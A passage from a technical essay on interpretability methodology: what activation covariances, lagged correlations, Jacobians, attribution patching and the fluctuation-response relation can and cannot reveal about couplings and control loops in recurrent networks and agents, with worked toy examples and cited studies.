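Substituting the equation into itself gives Σ = Q + AQAᵀ + A²Q(A²)ᵀ and so on. Each term is the contribution of noise that entered a given number of steps ago and has since spread through the system. In *Identifiability in Graphical Discrete Lyapunov Models*, Recke, Lumpp and colleagues (2026) express this in terms of paths. If the noise is independent across components, two components can covary only if some source reaches both in the same number of steps. The source may be one of the two, if its own memory retains the noise for as many steps as the noise takes to reach the other. If h₁ drives h₂ but has no memory, and nothing else connects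 them, their same-time correlation is zero, because h₁ has already taken a new, unrelated value by the time h₂ responds to the old one.

Σ is symmetric, so for n components it has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries, and the equation places only that many constraints on the n² couplings in A. Even if the researcher knows Q exactly, n(n−1)/2 dimensions of A remain undetermined. With 100 components, there are 5,050 equations for 10,000 couplings, leaving 4,950 dimensions free. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the count already assumes that Σ is known exactly.

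It is possible to write down every solution. The equation requires AΣAᵀ = Σ − Q, which holds for

A = (Σ − Q)^½ U Σ^(−½)

where U is any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or a reflection. The data therefore leave a rotation undetermined, and rotation is just what a feedback loop with couplings of opposite sign produces. Zweig, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations*, prove a related result for continuous time. They add a rotation among some of the components without changing the long-run distribution, and intervening on any of the other components fails to reveal it.

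Different solutions can imply different directions of influence between components. *Identifiability of VAR(1) model in a stationary setting* (Liu, 2025) gives two networks of three components with the same covariance matrix, up to rounding. In one, component 3 drives component 2 with a weight of 0.8. In the other, component 3 has no effect on component 2, but component 2 drives component 3 with a weight of 0.02.

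Covariances can determine the couplings under extra assumptions. *Identifiability in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (Dettling, Homs and colleagues, 2022) studies the continuous-time version with known, independent noise, assuming the researcher knows which couplings are zero. The covariances then always determine the remaining couplings if, and only if, no two components affect each other in both directions. Two-way pairs, the simplest feedback loops, are therefore the main obstacle. *Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs with Reciprocal Interactions* (Garcez Vicente and Salehkaleybar, 2026) shows that some can be recovered for almost all coupling values. This works if the two-way pairs do not overlap and each has its own neighbor that connects to just one member of the pair and belongs to no two-way pair. An ordinary recurrent layer does not meet this condition, because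 almost every pair of components in it is a two-way pair.

Recke and colleagues determine more about A by using features of the distribution that the covariance omits, such as skewness. If the noise is not Gaussian, these features can narrow A down to a finite number of candidates in most networks whose components all have some memory, even networks with loops. But their proof requires noise that is independent across components, and shared observations violate that requirement.

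### A loop that same-time correlations miss

The smallest case has two units and can be worked by hand:

h₁(t+1) = 0.5 h₁(t) + w h₂(t) + ε₁(t)

h₂(t+1) = −w h₁(t) + 0.5 h₂(t) + ε₂(t)

The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. If w is positive, h₂ raises h₁ and h₁ lowers h₂. A loop with couplings of opposite sign remains under every change of axes, so it is not an artifact of how the researcher chose the components.

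Multiplying A by its transpose gives 0.25 + w² in both diagonal positions. Off the diagonal it gives 0.5 × (−w) + w × 0.5 = 0. The solution of the covariance equation is therefore a matrix with the same variance s in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, where s = (0.25 + w²)s + 1, or

s = 1/(0.75 − w²)

The network is stable for w between −0.866 and 0.866. The same-time correlation is exactly zero throughout that range because the effect of h₂ on h₁ raises the covariance by as much as the effect of h₁ on h₂ lowers it.

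The variances don't identify the loop either. At w = 0.5 both variances are 2, but two unconnected units that each retain 0.707 of their previous value also have variance 2 and correlation zero, and so does the reversed loop, with w = −0.5. Any coupling matrix that is a rotation multiplied by 0.707 gives the same Σ. There are three known numbers (two variances and a covariance) and four unknown couplings, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined.

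The correlation is exactly zero because the two units have equal noise. If ε₂ has variance 4 instead of 1, the correlation at w = 0.5 becomes 0.12. If ε₁ has the larger variance instead, it becomes −0.12. The wiring is the same in both cases, so even the sign of a same-time correlation may depend on where the noise enters.

### What lags and partial correlations add

Lagged correlations reveal this loop. Averaging the product of h(t+1) and the transpose of h(t) gives AΣ, which is 2A at w = 0.5. Dividing by the variance, which is 2, gives a correlation of +0.5 between h₂ and the next value of h₁, and −0.5 between h₁ and the next value of h₂. Both correlations are zero for the unconnected pair, and their signs are swapped for the reversed loop. In general, AΣ is not symmetric and contains n² numbers. *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory* (Baldovin, Cecconi and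 Vulpiani, 2020) shows that these are enough to recover A if every component is recorded.

This works only if the researcher saves every step. The loop turns through exactly half a circle in four steps, so A⁴ is −0.25 times the identity matrix. A researcher who saved only every fourth hidden state would find no correlation between the units, either at the same time or from one saved state to the next. In models of the macaque cortex, Chang, Yang and Zhou also found that estimated connections depend on the sampling interval (*Simultaneously Determining Regional Heterogeneity and Connection Directionality from Neural Activity*, 2025).

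A single lagged correlation does not measure coupling either. In the example with the shared observation, neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the other, yet h₁ correlates at 0.62 with the next value of h₂, while h₂ correlates at only 0.34 with the next value of h₁. This difference could be mistaken for evidence that h₁ drives h₂, but it arises because h₂ has the longer memory.

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two components after removing what the other components can predict linearly at the same step. Researchers compute it from the inverse of Σ, so any two networks with the same Σ, such as Liu's pair, also have the same partial correlations. The two-unit loop has no other component to condition on, so its partial correlation equals its ordinary correlation, which is zero.

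Partial correlations can still help rule out indirect explanations. Brain researchers use them this way, and *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* reports that they remove many false connections but are unreliable without regularization, a penalty that keeps the estimates from following chance fluctuations. Partial correlations can also create false connections, because two unrelated components that both drive a third will appear linked once the researcher conditions on the third. According to *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation*, which treats models without time steps, the partial correlation between two regions is guaranteed to be zero only if neither affects the other and they have no common target.

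Timing also matters in a recurrent network. Suppose h₃ takes a new random value at each step, and h₁ and h₂ each copy h₃'s previous value and add independent noise. If h₃ and both noise terms have variance 1, h₁ and h₂ correlate at 0.5. Conditioning on the current value of h₃ leaves the correlation at 0.5, because that value has not yet reached h₁ or h₂. Conditioning on h₃'s value one step earlier reduces the correlation to zero.

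## Computing gradient sensitivities and what they leave out

Activation records leave many of a network's couplings undetermined, even with unlimited data. A researcher who has the agent's weights can instead compute the couplings exactly by differentiating the update rule. But each sensitivity computed this way describes the effect of a very small change at a single state, and claims about control loops usually concern larger changes over many states.

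### From the update rule to a Jacobian

A simple recurrent network updates its hidden state by

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U o(t))

The matrix W holds the recurrent weights and U holds the input weights. Each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, to its total input. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of unit i to unit j is the weight from j to i times the slope of tanh at unit i's total input. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) derives the same product of slopes and weights for each layer of an ordinary feedforward network. The weights stay fixed after training, but the slopes change with the state, so the sensitivities do too.

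Most agents have more complicated update rules, so researchers use automatic differentiation, software that tracks each elementary operation in an update and applies the chain rule to it. One backward pass from one component of the next state gives its sensitivities to all the current components, which form one row of the Jacobian J. The full Jacobian of a 100-unit network therefore takes 100 passes. If the components are perpendicular directions, the sensitivity of direction v to direction u is vᵀJu, where u and v are unit vectors.

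The Jacobian has to cover the complete recurrent state. An LSTM, a common recurrent design, carries both a hidden state and a cell state from step to step, so a Jacobian of the hidden state alone omits any influence that passes through the cell state.

For several steps, the researcher multiplies the Jacobians at the successive states, with the latest on the left:

J(t+k−1) ⋯ J(t+1) J(t)

Each entry of this product sums the contributions of all internal paths from one component to another over k steps. In the earlier toy network, the two-step entry from h₁ to h₂ is 0.42, which equals the intervention's effect after two steps. Summing the h₁-to-h₂ entries over all values of k gives the total effect.

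### Where to evaluate it, and how to check it

For a claim about a running agent, the natural choice is to compute gradients at the states it visits under the operating conditions in the claim. A fixed point is simpler to analyze, and *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) reports the eigenvalues of a trained network's Jacobian at its single fixed point. But those eigenvalues describe the network only near that point. Some researchers use artificial states instead. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of a simulated zebrafish, averages over 11 states in which every neuron is equally active.

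The researcher can check the Jacobian with finite differences. This means running the update twice, once with one component raised by ε and once with it lowered by ε, using the same observation and random numbers. The difference between the two results, divided by 2ε, should match the corresponding column of the Jacobian. If it doesn't, the code usually has a mistake, such as leaving out part of the state.

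The accuracy of the check depends on the size of ε. The slope of tanh at 0 is exactly 1, and the check gives 0.9967 with ε = 0.1 and 0.99997 with ε = 0.01. Much smaller values make the estimate worse, because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, and a change of one millionth in a component near 1 alters little more than the last digit. It is best to try several sizes and look for a range where the estimate is stable.

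This check also shows why a sensitivity is causal. It is the limit of an intervention in which we change one component, hold everything else fixed and record what the update produces. So a nonzero entry shows that the component has a direct effect at that state. That effect may still be small for changes of realistic size, and a component with a zero entry may still have an effect.

### Saturated units and closed gates

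Suppose B's next value is tanh(A). The slope is 1 − tanh²(A), which is 1 at A = 0. At A = 3 the slope is 0.0099, so B is about a hundred times less sensitive to A, although the connection is the same.

Lowering A from 3 to 0 reduces B by 0.995, but the gradient at 3 predicts a fall of only 3 × 0.0099, or 0.03. If A instead rises from 0 to 3, B increases by 0.995, while the gradient at 0 predicts an increase of 3, which is more than the whole range of tanh. The derivative can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate A's effect, depending on where the researcher evaluates it. Saturation can also change which units seem to matter most. In Moon's small feedforward networks, it shifted the dominant pattern of activity to a different group of units.

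Gates cause a more extreme version of the problem. In many recurrent networks, a gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and is an S-shaped function of its input. If a gate is at 0.001, its input must rise by 6.9 to open it halfway, but extrapolating from the gradient gives an increase of only 0.007 in the gate's value. Attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier position in a text, behave similarly. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the underlying score has changed by about log(1/α), which is also 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

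A zero gradient may be correct in some of these cases. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle sits far behind it, at position 20. Moving the obstacle slightly changes nothing, though putting it directly in front of the block would stop the push. They argue that the obstacle should not count as a cause, because otherwise every movable object in the room would count as one. That seems right for explaining a single event. However, a control loop may exist mainly to handle rare, large disturbances, and a claim that covers them needs to be tested with changes of that size.

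### Products over many steps

Small departures from 1 compound when multiplied over many steps. A disturbance that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step has only 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. If it instead grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, it ends up 117 times larger, so the linear prediction is that a push of 0.02 changes the target by 2.3. A tanh unit cannot change by more than 2, so the prediction must have failed before then.

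A vanishing product can be misleading too. Consider a unit that excites itself:

h(t+1) = tanh(2 h(t))

The unit has stable fixed points at 0.96 and −0.96 and can store one bit indefinitely by staying at either one. The Jacobian at both points is 0.17, so the ten-step product is less than a ten-millionth and small pushes fade quickly. But a single push of −1 moves the unit from 0.96 to just below zero, and it then settles at −0.96 and stays there. A researcher who looked only at gradients around the fixed points would miss this memory.

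### Directions the agent never visits

Suppose h₁ and h₂ are nearly identical throughout an agent's runs because both copy the same input, and a third component receives 5(h₁ − h₂). Its sensitivities to h₁ and h₂ are 5 and −5, perhaps the largest in the Jacobian. If h₁ and h₂ never differ by more than 0.001, together they contribute at most 0.005 to the third component.

To solve this, the researcher has to find the directions in which the whole state varies and compute the effect of a typical change along each. Multiplying each sensitivity by how much its source unit varies is not enough, because h₁ and h₂ may each vary a great deal. Here the state varies along h₁ + h₂, and a change in that direction has no effect on the third component. The Jacobian is still correct that changing h₁ alone would have a large effect, but the agent does not get into that situation without intervention.

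### Averages over contexts

Researchers often average Jacobians over many states to get one summary matrix. Suppose h₁ affects h₂ with a weight of 1 in half of a maze and −1 in the other half. The average sensitivity is zero, although h₁ strongly affects h₂ everywhere. Also reporting the average absolute sensitivity would reveal this effect.

The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. If h₂ affects h₃ with the same changing sign, the two-step effect of h₁ on h₃ is always 1 because the signs cancel within each product, but averaging each sensitivity before multiplying would give zero.

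Researchers sometimes average gradients to cancel effects specific to individual prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words a language model's internal activations dispose it to say. For each layer, they computed how a small change in its activations at one position in a text would alter the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They averaged the resulting Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts, then applied the model's own conversion from final activations to word scores. A single prompt's Jacobian mixes a general disposition to express a concept with the prompt's particular use of that concept, and they averaged to isolate the general disposition. A researcher making a claim about an agent's control loop may care about the particular use, which averaging could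 remove.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how much is lost when Jacobians are averaged over prompts. They tested several language models, including one that passes its activations through the same layers four times. On a scale where the identity map has size 1, the Jacobians near the target layer had sizes of about 1.3 to 1.5. Across more than one pass, the response varied so much between prompts that the averages shrank to between 0.13 and 0.3.

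A small average Jacobian does not rule out a consistent influence along a particular direction, because a few directions can remain even when most of the average has cancelled. In a standard language model, Wang and Reid averaged the Jacobians across 39 layers, and the resulting map agreed with the model's top-ranked output only 2% of the time. But when a prompt mentioned "the country shaped like a boot", the map still carried the concept of Italy to its target.

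### Gradients against actual patches

Interpretability researchers have compared gradients with larger interventions mainly to save computing time. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its value on another and measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying each component's gradient by the change in its activation.

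Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of this estimate as

actual effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. They divide the size of the first term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A score near zero suggests that the gradient is adequate, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

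In the tanh example, the score for the change from 3 to 0 is about 3, a clear warning that the first-order estimate is poor. Adding the second-order term raises the estimated fall only from 0.03 to 0.12, while the actual fall is 0.995. Zhang and Wang also have a version that divides the change into smaller steps and recomputes the derivatives at each, and three steps give 0.90. For the change from 0 to 3, the first-order estimate is three times too large, but the score misses this because the second derivative of tanh is zero at 0, which makes the score zero. All of the error is in the remainder, which the score omits.

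In language models, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the gradient estimate came from the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the full path from component to output was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the curvature at the component produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. Their multi-step method reduced the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter model. In a recurrent agent, the later time steps are part of the downstream network, so a component that responds almost linearly in one update may still have a strongly nonlinear effect ten steps later.

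How well gradients match interventions also varies between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimated and actual effects correlated at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at 0.089, no better than chance, in π0.5. Validating attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 would therefore not have justified using it on π0.5.

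Predicted influences can correlate well with actual effects overall and still be very wrong for individual pairs of features. *DifFRACT* (2026) examined learned features in an image generator, predicted how much each would influence the others, and then removed features one at a time from the original model. Pairs with similar predicted influence sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more in actual effect. Such errors matter for claims about control loops because these claims usually concern a few particular components.

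A component's actual effect also depends on the intervention used to measure it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which several components support the same decision. Patching any one of them can flip the decision, but removing any one is not enough to flip it. A gradient might agree with the patching result but not the removal result, so a researcher should specify which intervention the gradient is meant to predict.

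### A patch that moves through the hidden state

Two studies by the same researchers show in detail how much gradients can reveal about a recurrent network. Their network is a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will change. The environment is a square box with two discs bouncing off each other and the walls. The network's hidden state has 192 numbers.

The earlier study, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026), tested whether changing the hidden state once could make the network continue as if one disc had a different velocity. Liu and Chen ran the network on 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until one observation, in which they altered a single velocity component, and recorded the difference between the two hidden states. They then found the few directions that best captured these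 differences. A linear formula used the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change to calculate how much to add along each direction. After this patch, the network ran for 12 steps without further observations.

Patches with one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that worked. When Liu and Chen repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained networks, two passed in full. The third passed when the change in velocity affected a collision but fell short when there were no collisions. Random patches of the same size failed in all three networks. Patches meant to change a disc's position did not pass the equivalent controls, so the result is specific to velocity. Liu and Chen stress that although four directions are enough to introduce the change, the network's state is not necessarily four-dimensional.

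In a follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the difference between the patched and unpatched hidden states as the network ran. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7% of the difference (measured by squared length) still lay in the original four directions. They then computed the 192-by-192 Jacobian at each state of the unpatched run and multiplied these matrices to find where the four directions should have moved. The transported directions captured 86.9 to 97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8 to 98.3% after twelve.

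The effect of the patch had moved to other directions, along a path that depended on the state. Someone watching only the original directions might have concluded that it had faded. A claim that names fixed components could therefore be true at one step and leave out most of the influence at the next.

The transported patch also worked. At a later step, Chen and Liu added the change predicted by the Jacobians to the unpatched state and let the network continue. On a scale where 0 is no improvement over the unpatched run and 1 matches the original patch, the median results ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 across nine networks. For an LSTM with a six-direction patch and a combined state of 384 numbers, the results were between 0.89 and 0.99.

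They next asked which changes in the hidden state would affect the predicted future. The network has a decoder that converts its hidden state into the positions and velocities of the discs, eight numbers in all. For the prediction k steps ahead, the sensitivity to the present hidden state is

C(k) J(k−1) ⋯ J(1) J(0)

where C(k) is the Jacobian of the decoder at that step. Stacking these matrices for eight steps gives a response operator with 64 rows, one for each predicted number, and 192 columns, one for each component of the hidden state. In practice, Chen and Liu obtained the whole matrix by differentiating the eight-step prediction directly.

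To test the operator, they pushed the hidden state in 52 directions, each time by 10% of the size of the full patch. The operator ranked the effects almost perfectly, with median rank correlations between 0.9994 and 0.9999. Ranking was easier because some of the directions came from the operator itself, including four with the largest predicted effects and four with a predicted effect of zero. The test also doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right. But 32 of the directions were random, except that the most sensitive ones were excluded, so the result is still good evidence that the gradients were informative for pushes of this size.

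At the full size of the patch, a single gradient was much less accurate. Chen and Liu used the operator at the unpatched state to predict the patch's effect and divided the size of the error by the size of the actual effect. In cases without collisions, the median error was 0.19, 0.25 and 0.42 in the three networks. In cases where the patch changed a collision, it was 0.62, 0.85 and 1.16. Predicting no effect would give an error of 1, so for collisions in the third network the gradient was typically less accurate than that. Larger errors are expected with collisions, because a small change in velocity may only delay a collision, while a larger change can prevent it.

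The gradients themselves were accurate. When Chen and Liu computed them at 33 points between the unpatched and patched states and integrated, they recovered the full effect to within a few parts per million. Calculus guarantees this for a smooth function, so the match only confirms the arithmetic. Sensitivities can describe a large change if the researcher computes them along the whole path, though running the patched network is usually simpler.

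### The missing environmental path

The networks in these two studies received no observations after the patch, and all their actions were zero. This setup is suitable for testing internal influence, but in a running agent, activations can also affect later activations through the agent's actions and the observations that follow. The Jacobian of the update rule omits this path through the environment.

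That path takes at least two steps to act, and including it gives a two-step sensitivity of

J(t+1) J(t) + F(t+1) E(t) R(t)

Here R is the derivative of the action with respect to the hidden state, E is the derivative of the next observation with respect to the action, and F is the derivative of the update with respect to the observation. Longer periods add more terms, because the environment has its own state and can pass on the effect of an action many steps later.

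Omitting these terms can reverse the conclusion. Early in the training of Ger and Barak's sliding-mass agent, the swings grew, even though the Jacobian of the update rule alone would have suggested that any disturbance disappears almost at once.

If the simulator is differentiable, automatic differentiation can run through the agent and the environment together. Many simulators are not differentiable, and some actions have no useful derivative. A maze agent that always takes its highest-scoring move will make the same move after a very small push, so R is zero almost everywhere, although a larger push could send it down a different corridor. The alternative is to run the agent and simulator from the same state with the same random numbers, once with a push and once without, and repeat this for several sizes of push.

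### Jacobians of fitted models

Neuroscientists cannot compute a brain's derivatives directly, so they fit a model to recordings and differentiate the model. *A Universal Space of Brain Dynamics for Unveiling Cognitive Transitions* (2026) fits a deep network to brain scans and uses automatic differentiation to get a matrix of influences among 426 brain areas. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) models how the brain responds to features of an image and computes a separate Jacobian for each of 1,000 test images. These derivatives are exact for the fitted models, but accurate predictions are not enough to show that they also hold for the brain.

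In the earlier example, two components both copy the latest observation, so the agent's Jacobian is zero. If each observation is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, a model fitted only to the hidden states would predict each component's next value to be about 0.8 times its present value. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the 0.8 weight could fall on either component or be split between them. All of these fits predict equally well, and all have the wrong Jacobian.

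Chuck and colleagues measured such errors in simulations where they knew the true causes. They trained a network to predict an outcome from 90,000 recorded states, and counted an input as a cause wherever the network's gradient with respect to it exceeded a threshold. Even with the best threshold, this test was wrong 8.8% of the time with one possible cause, 41% with three separate causes and 46% when the causes formed a chain. In a simulated pushing task, it was wrong 22% of the time. A researcher who replaces a non-differentiable environment with a learned model to compute the environmental path runs the same risk.

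Another approach estimates the Jacobian from activity without fitting a predictive model. *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026) uses the timing of individual spikes to estimate how the firing rates of simulated neurons depend on their inputs. It checks the estimates against the effect of raising the rates by 3%. Agreement was weaker at low input rates because the method divides by a quantity that becomes small when there are few spikes, which magnifies any error.

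## Comparing correlations with gradients

A researcher can't check whether an activation record agrees with a Jacobian by comparing correlations with gradients entry by entry, because two components can correlate strongly when the sensitivity between them is zero, and hardly at all when it is large. In a linear network, however, a formula converts correlations into gradients exactly under a few conditions. If the result differs from the Jacobian, one or more of those conditions may not hold.

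### The fluctuation-response relation

Take the linear network from the covariance equation:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + ε(t)

A is the Jacobian, and the noise ε(t) has mean zero and is independent from step to step. Applying the equation t times, starting from step 0, gives

h(t) = Aᵗ h(0) + (noise from steps 0 to t − 1)

Let C(t) be the matrix of lagged covariances. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance between component j at one step and component i t steps later, so C(0) is the same-time covariance matrix Σ. To find C(t), we multiply both sides by the transpose of h(0) and average. The noise term averages to zero because noise from step 0 onward is independent of h(0). This leaves C(t) = Aᵗ C(0), and multiplying on the right by the inverse of C(0) gives

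C(t) C(0)⁻¹ = Aᵗ

The right side is a product of t Jacobians, so its entries are the sensitivities over t steps. The left side can be computed from just a recording of the undisturbed network. Physicists call this equation the fluctuation-response relation, and Baldovin and colleagues propose using it to find causal links without perturbing a system.

*Conceptual and practical approaches for investigating irreversible processes* (2024) points out that the noise need not be Gaussian. The noise can also affect several components at once. In an earlier example, two components with memories of 0.5 and 0.9 received the same observations and had a correlation of 0.69, though neither affected the other. Because those observations were independent over time, the formula correctly gives 0.5 and 0.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

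For a single step, C(1)C(0)⁻¹ is the matrix of coefficients from a linear regression of the next state on all components of the present one. Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues (2025), in *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data*, therefore apply standard regression tools, such as a penalty that sets small, spurious coefficients to zero. *Discrete-time reduced-order modeling of multiscale turbulent systems* (2026) warns that the statistical error grows rapidly with the delay, and looks for direct links only at the shortest time scale in the data.

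### Three components

Baldovin and colleagues illustrate the relation with three components, each with independent noise of variance 1:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + noise

y(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 y(t) + noise

z(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 z(t) + noise

Here x drives both y and z, which do not affect each other. The covariance equation gives a variance of 1.33 for x and 2.07 for each of y and z. The covariance of x with y or z is 0.44, and the covariance of y with z is 0.74.

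| Pair | Same-time correlation | Correlation at a lag of one step | Sensitivity over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to y | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| y to z | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |

The unconnected pair has the higher same-time correlation. The lag reverses the order, but still leaves a correlation of 0.29 where there is no influence.

C(1)C(0)⁻¹ gives y a coefficient of zero in the equation for the next value of z, even though the two have a covariance of 0.593. The next z is half of x plus half of the present z plus new noise, so y's covariance with x contributes 0.222 and its covariance with the present z contributes 0.370. These account for all of the 0.593, up to rounding, and leave nothing for y itself to explain. The whole matrix has the rows (0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which are the weights in the equations.

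The result also doesn't depend on how noisy each component is. If the noise in x has variance 4 instead of 1, the correlation between y and z rises from 0.36 to 0.69, but C(1)C(0)⁻¹ stays the same. Chibbaro and colleagues recovered the weights of this network from simulated data with four regression methods, whose accuracy improved at a similar rate as the number of samples grew.

Baldovin and colleagues also added a weak feedback from y to x, with a weight of 0.02, so that y can affect z through x. The response of z to y is still zero after one step, but after two it is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The delay before the first nonzero response therefore equals the number of links on the shortest path, unless the contributions of several paths cancel.

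Sensitivities need a common scale to be compared between pairs. Baldovin and colleagues multiply each sensitivity by the standard deviation of the source and divide by that of the target, so the sensitivity of 0.5 from x to y becomes 0.40. In a nonlinear network, the researcher should also average the Jacobian over the same states used to compute the covariances.

### Nonlinear update rules

The fluctuation-response relation has a more general form that allows the update rule to be nonlinear. Let ρ(h) be the probability density of the states the network visits. If ρ is smooth and inputs are independent over time, integrating by parts gives

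average of ∂hᵢ(t+1)/∂hⱼ(t) = −average of [hᵢ(t+1) × ∂ln ρ/∂hⱼ]

The left side is the average Jacobian. The right side is again a correlation, but between the next state and a quantity that depends on the shape of ρ. If the states are Gaussian with mean zero, that quantity is linear in h and the right side becomes C(1)C(0)⁻¹, so a regression can give the average Jacobian exactly even when the update rule is nonlinear. For other distributions, the researcher needs to know ρ, which is very hard to estimate for a hundred components.

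Baldovin and colleagues tested how well the simple formula works when its assumptions fail. They simulated three particles on a line, with the middle one coupled to the other two. Each particle moved in a potential (1 − r)x² + rx⁴ under random forces. At r = 0 the system is linear, and above r = 1 the potential has two wells. They pushed one particle by 0.01, averaged over a million runs, and compared the total effect on another particle with the formula's estimate. The error remained moderate for r around 1, where the distribution was already far from Gaussian. They attribute this to C(t)C(0)⁻¹ giving the best linear prediction of the later state, whatever the true dynamics are.

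This was a fairly gentle test. At r = 2, for example, the wells are only 0.125 deep. At the noise strength they used, a lone particle would be 1.3 times as likely to be at the bottom of a well as on top of the barrier, so it would cross freely between the wells.

The error can be much larger when the wells are deep. Suppose the self-exciting unit described earlier, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), is near 0.96 in half of the runs and near −0.96 in the other half, with a little noise. Its present value then predicts its next value almost perfectly, and the regression coefficient is close to 1, but the Jacobian at both points is 0.17. The coefficient correctly describes a switch from one value to the other, which lasts, while the Jacobian correctly describes a small push, which fades. Fitting the regression separately to each group of runs gives 0.17, which shows that the mismatch comes from pooling the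 two groups.

Chibbaro and colleagues instead fit a neural network to the recordings and perturb the fitted network. They report that this gives at least qualitative estimates of the causal links in fully nonlinear systems. When an agent's weights are available, however, perturbing the agent itself is more reliable.

### Activity in a few dimensions

C(0) has an inverse only if the states vary in every direction. Trained agents may barely meet this condition. In the maze agents of Li and colleagues, the information needed for navigation lay almost entirely in the few directions of the hidden state that best matched the agent's behaviour. When the researchers set those directions to values from a well-adapted agent and randomized the rest, the agent skipped its exploration, typically settling on a route after about 50 steps instead of 250.

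Fitted coefficients can differ from the Jacobian when two components copy the same input, as in the earlier example. A third component receives 5(h₁ − h₂), but h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so any two coefficients that sum to zero fit the record equally well. Software usually returns the smallest solution (using the pseudoinverse of C(0)), which is zero for both, while the Jacobian gives 5 and −5.

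For a fair comparison, the researcher can remove the unvisited directions from the Jacobian too, by multiplying it by the projection onto the directions in which the states vary. This turns 5 and −5 into zeros, and the two measures then agree, but only about what happens in ordinary runs. *Fluctuation-response theorem for Kullback-Leibler divergences to quantify causation* (Auconi, Friedrich and Giansanti, 2021) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the pushed state must be one the system could have reached without the push.

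Coefficient estimates are also very noisy in directions along which the activations vary only slightly. Suppose h₁ − h₂ has a standard deviation of 0.001, the third component has additional noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researcher has 10,000 independent samples. The standard error of the coefficient is then 0.1/(0.001 × 100) = 1, against a true value of 5. For a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 0.001. A large gap between the estimated coefficient and the gradient is therefore weak evidence that the two really differ if the activations hardly vary in that direction.

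### Persistent inputs and changing statistics

An agent's observations usually resemble the ones just before them, which violates the assumption of independence over time. Take the two components with memories of 0.5 and 0.9 again, but let each observation be 0.8 times the previous one plus noise. The Jacobian is unchanged, with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.9). The regression now gives

(1.01, −0.03)

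(0.51, 0.87)

h₁ has no effect on h₂, although the coefficient of 0.51 suggests a strong one. The coefficient arises because h₁ has the shorter memory, so its value mostly reflects recent observations, which predict the next one. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Adding the observation o(t) to the regression as a third predictor restores the coefficients of h₁ and h₂ to their true values, and the coefficient of o(t) gives the sensitivity to the observation. This works because the observation and the hidden state together determine the next hidden state, so it would fail if the researcher left out an input or part of the recurrent state.

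The formula also assumes that the statistics do not change over time, but they can change as an episode runs from a reset to a goal. In a linear network, the relation still holds at every step if the researcher computes the covariances across episodes, separately for each step. This requires more episodes than components, since otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. For nonlinear systems, *Formal Fluctuation-Response Relations for Non-Stationary Systems* (Sokolov, 2026) derives a general version in which the quantity correlated with the later state depends on two times instead of one.

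### Large random networks behave as if linear

*Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Clark, 2026) proves that strong nonlinearity hardly affects the covariances in one class of networks. These networks have N units whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. Each unit passes its input through a nonlinear function, such as an S-shaped curve. In the main example, the activity is chaotic if g is above 1, even without external input.

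Clark shows that when N is large, the covariances of such a network, with or without a lag, match those of a linear network with the same weights and independent noise in each unit. In the main example, the linear units respond with the average slope of the S-shaped curve. At g = 2.5, g times this slope is 0.96, so the slope is about 0.38. The noise represents the part of a unit's activity that is not a linear response to its input. Clark proves that the correlations between these parts in different units are too small to spoil the match.

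The typical covariance between two units shrinks as 1/√N, and the error of the linear formula shrinks faster, as 1/N. In simulations with up to 10,000 units, the error fell almost that fast, with exponents between −0.90 and −0.96 instead of −1.

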